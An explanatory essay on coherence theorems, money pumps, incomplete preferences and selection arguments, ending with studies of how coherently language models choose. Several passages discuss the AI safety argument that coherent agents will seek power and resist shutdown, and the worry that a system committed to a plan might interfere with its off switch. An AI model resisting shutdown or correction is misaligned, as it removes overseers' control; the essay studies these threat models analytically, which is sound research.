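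Another kind of Dutch book works against people who don't revise their opinions by Bayes' rule. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of snow tomorrow, and an 80% chance that the train will be late if it snows. But whenever it does snow, she lowers her estimate for the train to 60%. Tonight, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $8 that pays $10 if the train is late, with her money back if it doesn't snow. He also makes an even bet with her, in which she wins $1 if it snows and loses $1 if it doesn't. If it snows, he buys the ticket back for $6, which she now thinks is fair, so she has lost $2 on the ticket and won $1 on the bet. If it doesn't snow, she gets her refund and loses the even bet, so she is $1 down either way. The bookmaker in these arguments isn't supposed to know more than his victim, as *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* explains, so Ann must also know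 about her habit.

These arguments constrain only Ann's beliefs. They assume that every dollar matters equally to her, that she will take either side of a bet at her own price, and that taking bets one at a time commits her to the whole set. These assumptions let an observer infer Ann's probabilities from her prices. Even *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, which looks for more general versions, has to introduce money and contracts that pay out if a given proposition is true. Wentworth remarks that many coherence theorems do much the same without a market, using the trade-offs an agent accepts as prices.

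### Utilities from lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem restricts preferences and takes the probabilities as given. It is about someone choosing between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, she considers X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if she considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she considers X at least as good as Z.
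- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

Her preferences satisfy all four exactly when some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The axioms also give a way to find the utilities. Suppose she prefers a bicycle to a coat and a coat to nothing, and we set the utility of the bicycle at 1 and of nothing at 0. Completeness and continuity guarantee that she is indifferent between the coat and some probability of getting the bicycle. If that probability is 0.7, so is the coat's utility. By independence, she remains indifferent when a 70% chance of the bicycle replaces the coat in any gamble. A 50% chance of the coat is therefore as good to her as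 a 35% chance of the bicycle, so she must prefer it to a 30% chance of the bicycle.

Savage's theorem yields the probabilities as well. His options are acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world with no probabilities attached. If someone would rather win the bicycle if it rains than if the home team wins, she considers rain more likely, and comparing rain with runs of coin tosses in the same way narrows her probability of rain down to a number. This works only if the bicycle is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, which Savage's axioms assume. The gardener's case had no such assumption, so nobody could tell whether she thought frost was likely or just very bad.

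Neither theorem involves a trade, an opponent or a loss. Any practical reason to obey the axioms has to come from elsewhere, and money pumps are the usual candidate.

### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms with a series of such pumps. It begins with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the title is better and the pay only slightly lower. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. She starts with A and bribes the dean with $20 to swap it for C, then pays another $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her C again.

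The professor can avoid this version if she knows that there will be exactly three offers. She can predict that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would lead her back to A with less money. She likes that less than C, so she takes C and stops trading.

Gustafsson then changes the schedule, and the dean announces all of it in advance. The professor may first pay $20 to keep A, which ends the meeting. If she refuses, she may swap A for B at no charge, which also ends the meeting. If she refuses that, she may swap A for C, and if she refuses again, she keeps A. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would take B, which she prefers. The opening choice is then between B and A minus $20. She prefers A to B even after losing $20, so she pays. She pays because she looks ahead, although she could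 have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

The pump works only against cycles, and Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that preferences can be intransitive without containing one. For example, suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three. She is indifferent within each pair but prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson also argues against such preferences, but he assumes that they are complete. Most of the project depends on this assumption, including his arguments for independence and continuity. For continuity, he claims only something close to a money pump.

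### Thornley's objection

Thornley finds the same short argument in many posts and papers on AI safety. The first premise is that there are theorems according to which an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents can be represented as expected-utility maximisers. Authors often then predict that such agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

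Thornley attacks the premise about theorems. By a coherence theorem he means a result of exactly the kind it describes, and he denies that there are any. For him a strategy is dominated if an alternative is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. That differs a little from the statisticians' definition, which compares results state by state. He then checks the results that people cite:

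| Result | What it assumes | What it yields | Role of dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch book arguments | Betting at one's own prices | Probabilities, revised by Bayes' rule | Central, but for beliefs only |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms on preferences; known probabilities | Utilities | None |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences between acts | Utilities and probabilities | None |
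| Cox | Axioms on degrees of belief | Probabilities | None |
| Complete class | Complete, transitive preferences between actions in each state | A prior | Central |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but Thornley objects that it starts from preferences that are already complete. The assumption is built into the loss table, which has a single number in each cell. In the gardener's table, that number is the count of dead trays. If she also cared about the view from her kitchen window, and had no rate of exchange between the view and the trays, no single number could represent her loss. Her rules would then have no risk points for the hyperplane in Wald's proof to separate.

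Thornley calls money pumps arguments rather than theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may be false. Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and constructed a small theorem to show that coherence theorems exist. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, where a negative price means it would want compensation, and suppose no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from Leeds to York and from York to Hull, it must demand payment to go from Hull to Leeds, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

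Thornley accepted the proof but denied that the result is a coherence theorem, because it excludes only cycles. Shah's agent also has complete preferences by construction, since it has a price for every move. Shah granted that no theorem fits Thornley's definition but found the definition odd. People seldom list every assumption when they describe a theorem in English, and he thought it unfair to read their summaries as if they did. Other critics use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that links not harming one's own interests to some kind of consistency, and many results qualify. Thornley and Shah agreed on a point that matters more than the name: the disputed premise becomes a theorem once it is restricted to agents with complete and transitive preferences. The remaining question is whether selection would produce such agents.

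### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, because an agent that has to choose between two options can lack a preference without being indifferent. Adding a small bonus to one option shows the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, and adding a dollar to the egg won't change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

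Savage worried about how to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which always holds between two options in at least one direction. This guarantees completeness, but transitivity can then fail. Suppose the egg is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the egg minus a dollar. Transitivity would imply that the egg is not preferred to the egg minus a dollar, which is absurd.

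Gaps in preferences are easy to overlook because many procedures don't let people report them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the practice of requiring people who rate answers for AI training to always state a preference, even when they find two answers incomparable.

Thornley credits the following money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The collector prefers A to A− but can't rank either against B. She starts with A. A dealer offers her B for it, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may well accept. He then offers A− for B, and she may accept that too. If she does, she ends up with the egg minus a dollar, when she could have kept the egg.

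Unlike the professor, she could have avoided the loss, because her preferences didn't require her to accept either trade. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took the album, so under this rule she must refuse A− and keep the album. The rule doesn't give her a preference between the album and A−, so she could take either if offered both on another day.

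The rule would be a poor defence if it sometimes made her choose something she liked less. Thornley argues that it never does if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids X because she earlier turned down A, which is better, and the only alternative, Y, is even worse than X. Then both X and Y are worse than A. But she would have foreseen this and would not have turned down A.

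One critic challenged Thornley to describe something an agent, as opposed to an inert rock, would do that is incoherent and yet not dominated. Thornley pointed out that a rock is the wrong comparison anyway, because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Another commenter gave a better example: an agent that wants more apples and more bananas, accepts any trade that brings more of one and no less of the other, has no rate of exchange between them, and follows Thornley's rule. It is hard to see what would eliminate such an agent.

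### Gustafsson's other pump

Gustafsson's book, published before Thornley's post, already contains a reply to rules of this kind. He holds that a choice should depend only on the options still open, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Once the collector has the album, the egg is no longer on offer, so the fact that she could have kept it shouldn't affect her choice. Accepting A− in place of B therefore can't be the mistake, and if the two trades together are irrational, the mistake must be the first trade. He concludes that she should take precautions by never moving on to a choice that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off.

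A cautious collector keeps the egg and escapes the simple pump. But Gustafsson has designed another pump for cautious people. The dealer announces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. At the fourth offer, she can't rank the egg against the album minus $1, so she might end up with either. At the third, she can have the album for nothing. If she refuses, she might end up with the album minus $1 and can get nothing she prefers to the album, so she cautiously swaps. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album, which she can't rank, so she might end up with either. If she refuses the first offer, she might end up with the egg minus $2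 and can get nothing she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she accepts and pays the dollar.

Thornley's rule stops this pump as well. A collector who has refused to keep the egg for $1 won't pay $2 for it, and one who has refused the album for nothing won't pay $1 for it. She can safely turn down the opening offer and ends up with the egg or the album at no cost.

The disagreement is therefore about Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson accepts that denying the principle would block his argument, and he addresses challenges to it later in the book. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between incomparable holidays to argue that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

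For selection theorems, Thornley's argument is stronger than Gustafsson's. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and perhaps a rational person should disregard the egg she gave up. But a collector who remembers the offers she has refused, and acts on that memory, keeps her dollar, so she avoids bankruptcy even if her reasons are bad. The case for completeness is stronger for systems without memory, which can't follow the rule.

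### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) turned the defence of gaps into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He sets a high standard, requiring an agent to be safe both from pumps that force it to lose, like the dean's, and from pumps in which it could lose by choosing arbitrarily, like the trade from egg to album and back.

He starts from a weak condition on preferences that Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) had used in place of completeness and transitivity. If an agent considers each option in a chain at least as good as the next, and the chain returns to its starting point, then none of those preferences may be strict. Preferences meet this condition exactly when they can be extended to a complete, transitive ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists require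 no more than this of a rational agent.

Petersen adds a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent looks at the plans that are acceptable to it now, discards any that are strictly worse than an earlier alternative, and follows any of the rest. He proves that in a known sequence of choices, such an agent always ends up with something that no other available plan could have improved on. The result also holds when chance events come between the choices.

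Thornley's simpler rule can permit a needless loss when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides what the collector starts with, the album on heads or the egg on tails, and a dealer then offers to swap it for the other for $1. Thornley's rule permits the swap in both cases, because she never turns down anything better than what she gets. But if she always swaps, she has the same even chance of the egg or the album as if she never swaps, and she is $1 poorer. Petersen's agent compares whole plans before the toss, so it rules out always swapping.

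One of Thornley's critics concluded from cases like this that the more chance there is in the environment, the more an agent has to complete its preferences in advance to avoid dominated plans. Wentworth made a similar point in a comment on Petersen's post, saying that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the agent could have picked a different plan, and may do so next time. Once the agent has started on a plan, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that outcome to the ones other plans would have led to.

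Wald's proof supports Wentworth's point about a single run. Suppose the collector can randomise between plans and a finite set of utility functions represents her preferences, so that she prefers one thing to another when all the functions agree. The functions can then replace the states in the proof, as people did in Demski's version, so any plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted average of the functions. That average is itself a utility function without gaps. In a single run, a careful planner with gaps in her preferences therefore behaves exactly as some ordinary maximiser could. Her gaps show only when she faces similar choices again and her behaviour fits a different average.

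Whether this counts as completing her preferences depends on why one is asking. Thornley asks because he hopes to build AI systems that have no preference about when they shut down, and so no reason to interfere with the off switch. Wentworth worries that a system which has settled on a plan might interfere with the switch to protect that plan. Petersen answers that other parts of Thornley's proposal are supposed to prevent this, and that gaps alone were never meant to do so.

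Petersen also considers an agent that doesn't know what choices are coming. Its past refusals can then restrict its choice between options that it can't compare, but he shows that this effect is limited. If preference and comparability are both transitive, the options fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. If there are also no chance events, at least one option in each group stays open to arbitrary choice, however long the sequence gets. The collector may learn to insist on the best egg and the best album, but her choice between those two can stay arbitrary.

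Incomplete preferences also create a difficulty under uncertainty that doesn't involve trading. Suppose the collector has two ways of valuing her options. On one, the egg is worth 10, the album 0 and a brass lamp 4. On the other, the album is worth 10, the egg 0 and the lamp 4. Both value a coin toss between egg and album at 5, so she prefers the toss to the lamp, yet she can't say that either prize is better than the lamp. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that preferences with gaps over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both the independence axiom and the principle that a preferred lottery must contain some prize better than some prize in the other. It isn't clear that violating either one would cost an agent any money.

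Thornley conceded in the discussion of his post that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. But he denies that money pumps would push an agent that already has gaps in its preferences to become one.

### When everything maximises something

Shah raised a different objection to coherence arguments, which would apply even if the completeness assumption were justified. If a utility function can take whole histories of the universe as its input, any behaviour maximises one, because the function can assign 1 to the history that the system actually produces and 0 to every other history. A rock that lies still then maximises expected utility. So does the professor who hands the dean $60, since the history in which she does so gets the highest score, and by that measure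 she has lost nothing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same point about utilities over trajectories and action histories.

Gustafsson faces another form of the problem, because the professor might say that she doesn't mind having A minus $20 but does mind having it *when she could have kept A for nothing*. If those are different outcomes, she can refuse to pay without contradicting her preferences. But then anyone could excuse any behaviour by describing the outcomes finely enough. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference, and argues that nobody should care about options that are already gone. His money-pump argument then works, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't supply.

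Shah's remedy is to assume that there is some resource the system doesn't value for its own sake, and that the system cares about other things the resource can help bring about. A system that gives up the resource for nothing has then lost something, and the arguments have consequences. He concludes that intelligence or coherence in an AI system doesn't show that the system pursues goals in any worrying sense. People who believe that it will pursue goals in that sense need further arguments, and he considers some of those plausible.

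Wentworth thought many readers had wrongly concluded that coherence theorems have no content. In his view, the theorems translate a notion of resources and outcomes into a notion of expected-utility maximisation, and the translation is trivial only if the original notion is trivial. Limited resources are everywhere, and even *E. coli* has to use them efficiently. Suppose a bacterium spends two units of energy to reach a sugar molecule when it could have reached an identical one with one unit. A theorem that rules out such waste could turn out to be wrong about bacteria. Wentworth counts that possibility in the theorem's favour, because the failure would reveal something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it.

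He also thought that the trick with histories works less well when we know what a system would have done in other circumstances, and Shah agreed. They may have conceded too much, because if histories include the system's actions, we can give a score of 1 to every history in which each action is the one the system would have taken. That covers circumstances that never arose as well as those that did. Restricting what the utilities are about seems to limit the trick more than adding data about behaviour does.

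Shah and Wentworth ended up close to agreement on the main point. Shah accepted that it is often easy to see what counts as a resource for a particular system, and that the theorems then have content. Wentworth accepted that Shah was criticizing the abstract argument that intelligence implies danger, made without examining any particular system.

### What the arguments take for granted

Completeness is the assumption that people argue about most, but the arguments depend on several others that their authors don't always state.

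A money pump argument requires preferences to stay fixed, because the axioms apply to someone's preferences at one moment and a pump takes time. Gustafsson states explicitly that his agents don't change their minds during the sequence of offers. If the professor moved to contract C in June because she was in debt, and paid to return to A in September after an inheritance, she would have paid twice and might regret neither payment.

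Many of the arguments also don't allow for internal state, meaning anything inside the system, such as memory or hunger, that can change its choice when the offers are the same. An animal may prefer water after a meal and food after a drink. An observer who records only its choices will see it alternate and may think it inconsistent. Thornley's rule also requires internal state, because the collector has to remember what she has refused, and Decision-Tree Separability in effect forbids using such memories. Wentworth has pointed out that systems trained by machine learning often have internal state, so the problem isn't limited to animals.

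The system must be able to bet on the outcomes. Ann's tickets work because she and the bookmaker can both look at the station clock. Savage's theorem requires much more, since the system must have preferences between all sorts of acts, including ones that nobody could offer, such as an act that brings a dry walk home whether or not it rains.

There must also be something like money, which the system always wants more of and can hand over in small amounts that add up. Gustafsson needs a version of this when he assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least some tiny price to get the thing they prefer. Energy may play this role for an organism, but it is unclear what would play it in many trained systems.

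Finally, a money pump or Dutch book works only if somebody makes the offers. The philosopher David Lewis remarked that there aren't many sneaky bookmakers around, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. He didn't think this mattered, because he saw a Dutch book only as a way to expose a contradiction in someone's opinions. It matters a great deal in a selection theorem, because a professor whose cyclic preferences nobody exploits is as safe from selection as the trader with absurd views about tin.

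## When selection favours the undominated strategy

A dominated strategy always has a better alternative, but selection can favour that alternative only if it turns up and does better on the problems that arise. Wentworth himself expects selection to produce undominated behaviour provided that the range of strategies is rich enough and the process can find the better ones. In his review of Wentworth's proposal, Thomas Kwa took its main lesson to be that any argument involving coherence should ultimately be stated in terms of selection.

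### Why dominated strategies last

Sometimes selection can't reach the better strategy. In regions with malaria, people who carry one copy of the sickle-cell variant of a gene survive better than people with no copies, who get worse malaria, and people with two, who get sickle-cell disease. A population in which everyone had one copy would be the healthiest, but it couldn't persist into the next generation, because on average a quarter of the children would inherit two copies and a quarter none. Similarly, gradient descent can miss a better network if the small steps leading to it pass through worse ones, because each step has to improve the score.

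Even a reachable improvement may not spread if the problem it solves never comes up, as with the trader's views about tin. When the problem does come up, the loss must be large enough to affect who survives. Luck also affects which organisms leave offspring, and in a population of N breeding individuals it outweighs any advantage much smaller than 1/N. Suppose a wasteful habit reduces an organism's expected offspring by one in 100,000. Selection will tend to remove the habit from a population of a billion bacteria, but in a mammal species with 10,000 breeding adults, the habit may spread or disappear by chance. Similarly, a bank can keep a foolish trader for decades if profits from the rest of its business cover his losses.

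### The Kelly criterion

In repeated betting, we can trace every step from a strategy to its survival. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956) described a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable private wire and reinvests her winnings.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. She stakes the same fraction f of her wealth on each toss, so a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If she starts with W₀ and wins H of n bets, she ends with

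Wₙ = W₀ · (1 + f)^H · (1 − f)^(n − H).

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives her average growth per bet:

(1/n) · ln(Wₙ/W₀) = (H/n) · ln(1 + f) + (1 − H/n) · ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, H/n settles down to 0.6, so the growth rate settles down to

g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth from a single bet, so maximising expected log wealth at every toss also makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run. The slope of g is zero where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she should stake 20% of her wealth each time.

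| Stake | Log growth per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets, from $1 | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 50% | −0.034 | $13,781 | $0.03 |
| 100% | ruin | about $83 million | $0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, but beyond 20% a shrinking group of lucky gamblers accounts for more and more of it. Among gamblers who stake everything, about one in 27,000 still has any money after 20 tosses, and she has $1,048,576, which brings the group's average to $38. If they keep staking everything, each of them eventually goes broke with probability 1.

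Leo Breiman proved the general result in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961): with probability 1, a gambler who maximises expected log wealth eventually becomes richer, by any factor you like, than anyone with a substantially different strategy. She also reaches a distant target in close to the shortest expected time.

No strategy dominates staking everything, because staking everything earns the most if every toss comes up heads. It is also Bayes-optimal for someone who knows the coin's odds and wants to maximise their average winnings in dollars. Selection can therefore remove an undominated strategy, as well as keep a trait that a better alternative beats, as in the sickle-cell case.

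The result depends on the gambler carrying her wealth from one bet to the next. If she received a fresh dollar every morning and banked whatever she had in the evening, she would do best by staking the whole dollar, for an average of $1.20 a day. A loss would then take only that day's dollar and wouldn't reduce what she could bet later.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent years arguing with people who took Kelly's formula as advice. He made his main attack in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971) and restated it in 1979 in a paper whose every word but the last has one syllable.

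Samuelson accepted that the Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up ahead, but he denied that this gives everyone a reason to copy her, because the unlikely outcomes can be large enough to matter however many bets there are. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything, since that gives the highest average wealth at any horizon. Someone who is more afraid of losses, with a utility of −1/W, should stake about 10% on every toss. She will almost certainly keep falling further behind the Kelly gambler without having made a mistake by her own standards.

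This is a good objection to Kelly's formula as a rule for everyone, but not as a prediction of who will hold the money. The gambler who stakes everything may be right about what she wants and still lose all her money within a week. After enough tosses, nearly all the wealth belongs to people who bet as if they valued its logarithm, though perhaps none of them does, and a simple program that always stakes 20% would do just as well.

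### Markets as selection

In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that markets remove people who make bad economic decisions, so economists can treat the survivors as rational. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) tested this idea mathematically in *Evolution and Market Behavior*.

In a simple version of their market, one of two events happens each day, and traders buy tickets that pay out on one event or the other. Everyone reinvests the same share of her wealth. If Ann spends a fraction a of her investment on tickets for the first event, and that event happens, her wealth changes in proportion to a divided by the ticket's price. Bob faces the same price, so it cancels when we compare them. The ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's changes by a factor of a/b if the first event happens and (1 − a)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. If p is the true probability of the first event, the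 logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

p · ln(a/b) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Ann does best by setting a = p, dividing her money in proportion to the true probabilities. A trader with logarithmic utility does this if her beliefs are right. Among traders who divide their money in proportion to their own beliefs, wealth moves just as Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses. This matters for whether a market as a whole behaves like one agent.

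Suppose p is 0.6 and Bob, who knows nothing, splits his money evenly. If Ann sets a at 0.6, she gains on him by 0.020 a day. This is the same figure as in the coin game, because betting against someone who splits evenly is equivalent to betting at even odds. Now suppose Ann knows the true probability but is fond of risk, so she puts 90% of her money on the first event. She then falls behind Bob by 0.29 a day. A trader with accurate beliefs who maximises the wrong utility function can therefore lose everything to an ignorant one.

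Alvaro Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, changed one assumption, letting traders choose how much to save, and got a result much closer to Friedman's. Blume and Easley (2006) generalised this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* They assumed complete markets, where traders can buy and sell contracts on every relevant event at every date. They also assumed that the economy's total resources neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing, and that a trader who is about to consume nothing will give up almost anything for a little more.

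In such a market, two traders i and j exchange contracts until, for every possible history h of t days,

uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = K · (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ · Pⱼ(h)/Pᵢ(h).

Here c is what a trader consumes after that history, u′(c) is how much she would value a little more, β is her discount factor (higher for more patient people), P(h) is the probability she gave to that history in advance, and K is a constant. If the two are equally patient and j forecasts better, the last fraction grows without limit on the history that happens. Since j can't consume more than the whole economy produces, uⱼ′ can't fall to zero. That means uᵢ′ has to grow without limit and cᵢ has to shrink towards zero. In effect, i sold her consumption in the futures she thought unlikely, and one of them happened. The shapes of their utility functions don't affect who survives, so a fondness for risk no longer ruins a good forecaster.

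Patience can still outweigh accuracy. Suppose the well-informed trader has a discount factor of 0.96, and the one who thinks the chances are even has 0.99. The well-informed trader loses about 0.041 each day (−ln 0.96). The other loses about 0.010 (−ln 0.99) plus 0.020 for his bad forecasts, or 0.030 in total, so he ends up with everything. Even among equally patient traders who all approach the truth by Bayes' rule, the market favours those who started with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because they made smaller errors along the way.

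These conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley found that utility functions can then affect survival, and that traders with wrong beliefs can drive out traders with right ones, for example because a mistaken belief leads them to save more. In a complete market, a trader ruined by bad forecasts may still work, but her wages go to the people she sold them to in advance. If the law stops her from selling her future wages, she can keep living on them even if her forecasts never improve. Real markets usually have limits of this kind, so the theorems give a reason to expect accurate prices only for events on which people can bet heavily and often.

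### Shared and individual risk

Offspring multiply as wealth does, so organisms face a problem like the gambler's. In *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, Arthur Robson (1996) found that the strategy selection favours depends on whether relatives have the same good or bad luck.

In a simple model of a desert plant, each seed either sprouts or stays dormant for a year. A seed that sprouts leaves five seeds if the year is wet and none if it is dry, while a dormant seed remains one seed either way. Half of all years are wet, so a sprouting seed leaves 2.5 seeds on average, compared with one for a dormant seed. But if the whole desert has the same weather, a type that always sprouts dies out in the first dry year.

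If a mutation makes each seed sprout with probability 0.375, the mutant type multiplies by 0.375 × 5 + 0.625 = 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.625 in a dry year. Over one wet and one dry year, it multiplies by 2.5 × 0.625 = 1.5625, or 1.25 a year, which is the highest rate any sprouting probability can achieve. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging, and Dan Cohen worked out the theory for desert annuals in the 1960s. The best sprouting probability is the same as the fraction Kelly's formula gives for a bet at four to one.

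If rain falls on scattered patches instead, so that half the seeds get water every year, each seed's odds are unchanged, but the type that always sprouts multiplies by 2.5 annually and the hedgers by only 1.5625. Selection favours the type with the highest expected number of offspring when risks are independent, and the type with the highest expected logarithm of growth when everyone shares them. Robson concluded that evolution should make individuals more willing to take a gamble alone than one with the same odds that their whole population shares.

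Expected-utility theory cannot represent this distinction if the outcomes are an individual's own offspring. An agent that satisfies the independence axiom never strictly prefers a random mixture of two options to both options. Yet when all seeds face the same weather, lineages whose seeds randomise whether they sprout outgrow lineages whose seeds always sprout or never sprout. We can restore the theory by treating the whole lineage as a single expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, but a lineage has no brain and no single body.

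### A learner that settles for less

Selection in the desert favours lineages, at the expense of many individual seeds. Some AI training methods have the opposite bias, because they reward individual actions and can produce a worse overall policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The learners in the paper keep a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

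They apply this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. In the version for learning machines, he can predict how likely the machine is to make each choice. If the machine takes only the opaque box with probability p, taking that box alone brings an average reward of 10p, and taking both brings 10p + 5.

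Whatever p is, taking both boxes is worth 5 more. A learner that compares the two actions will therefore take both more and more often, and as it does so, p falls and the rewards for both actions fall with it. The average reward of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the learner drifts towards an income of 5 when it could have had 10. Among fixed policies, always taking one box is plainly better than always taking both. The training process selects the worse one because it compares actions while holding the current policy fixed.

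Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best once the decision is made. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates of the value of its actions become accurate, and it ends up choosing only the actions it values most, any policy it settles on is ratifiable. If another action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually value it more and abandon the policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem.

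The learner may also never settle. In another puzzle, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will wait for him there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. But a common type of learner always chooses the option it currently rates highest, apart from occasional exploration, so it can't divide its choices evenly and can't converge. Another common type gradually becomes less random. In experiments with a similar game, it usually found the right mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough. The researchers also constructed a problem in which learners of that type almost surely never converge.

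These theorems apply to learners that assign values to actions. A learner that assigns values to whole policies can discover that taking one box pays better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. A learner that stops experimenting early may also keep taking one box by luck. Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to only partly resemble Newcomb's problem. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to drive cautiously, and other drivers then learn that they can cut in front of it.

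### Do trained language models choose coherently?

Language models have gone through a great deal of selection, but it isn't obvious that any of it punishes incoherent choices. Early training rewards predicting text, and later stages reward answers that pass tests or please graders. None of these stages takes money from a model with cyclic preferences. Coherence theorems therefore give only weak grounds for predicting how these models choose, but several groups have measured their choices.

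Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and looked for utilities that would predict the answers. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time. Larger models also fitted a utility function better, and their utility for a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the questions allowed free answers, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which is some evidence about structure as well as behaviour. They concluded that value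 systems emerge in these models as they grow.

Part of this coherence may come from the method, since forced choices hide preferential gaps. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, regardless of which outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit better. But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern, and telling the two apart would require adding a small bonus to one option, as with the egg and the album.

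Utilities that fit one set of questions are also easier to find than utilities that still fit when the wording changes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, the unit of text it produces, its choice rule is exactly a standard economic model of noisy utility maximisation. Choices from any one menu can therefore be described by utilities, and the test is whether those utilities carry over to other menus. In that study, the models' choices were coherent about economic content but changed with features that should have made no economic difference.

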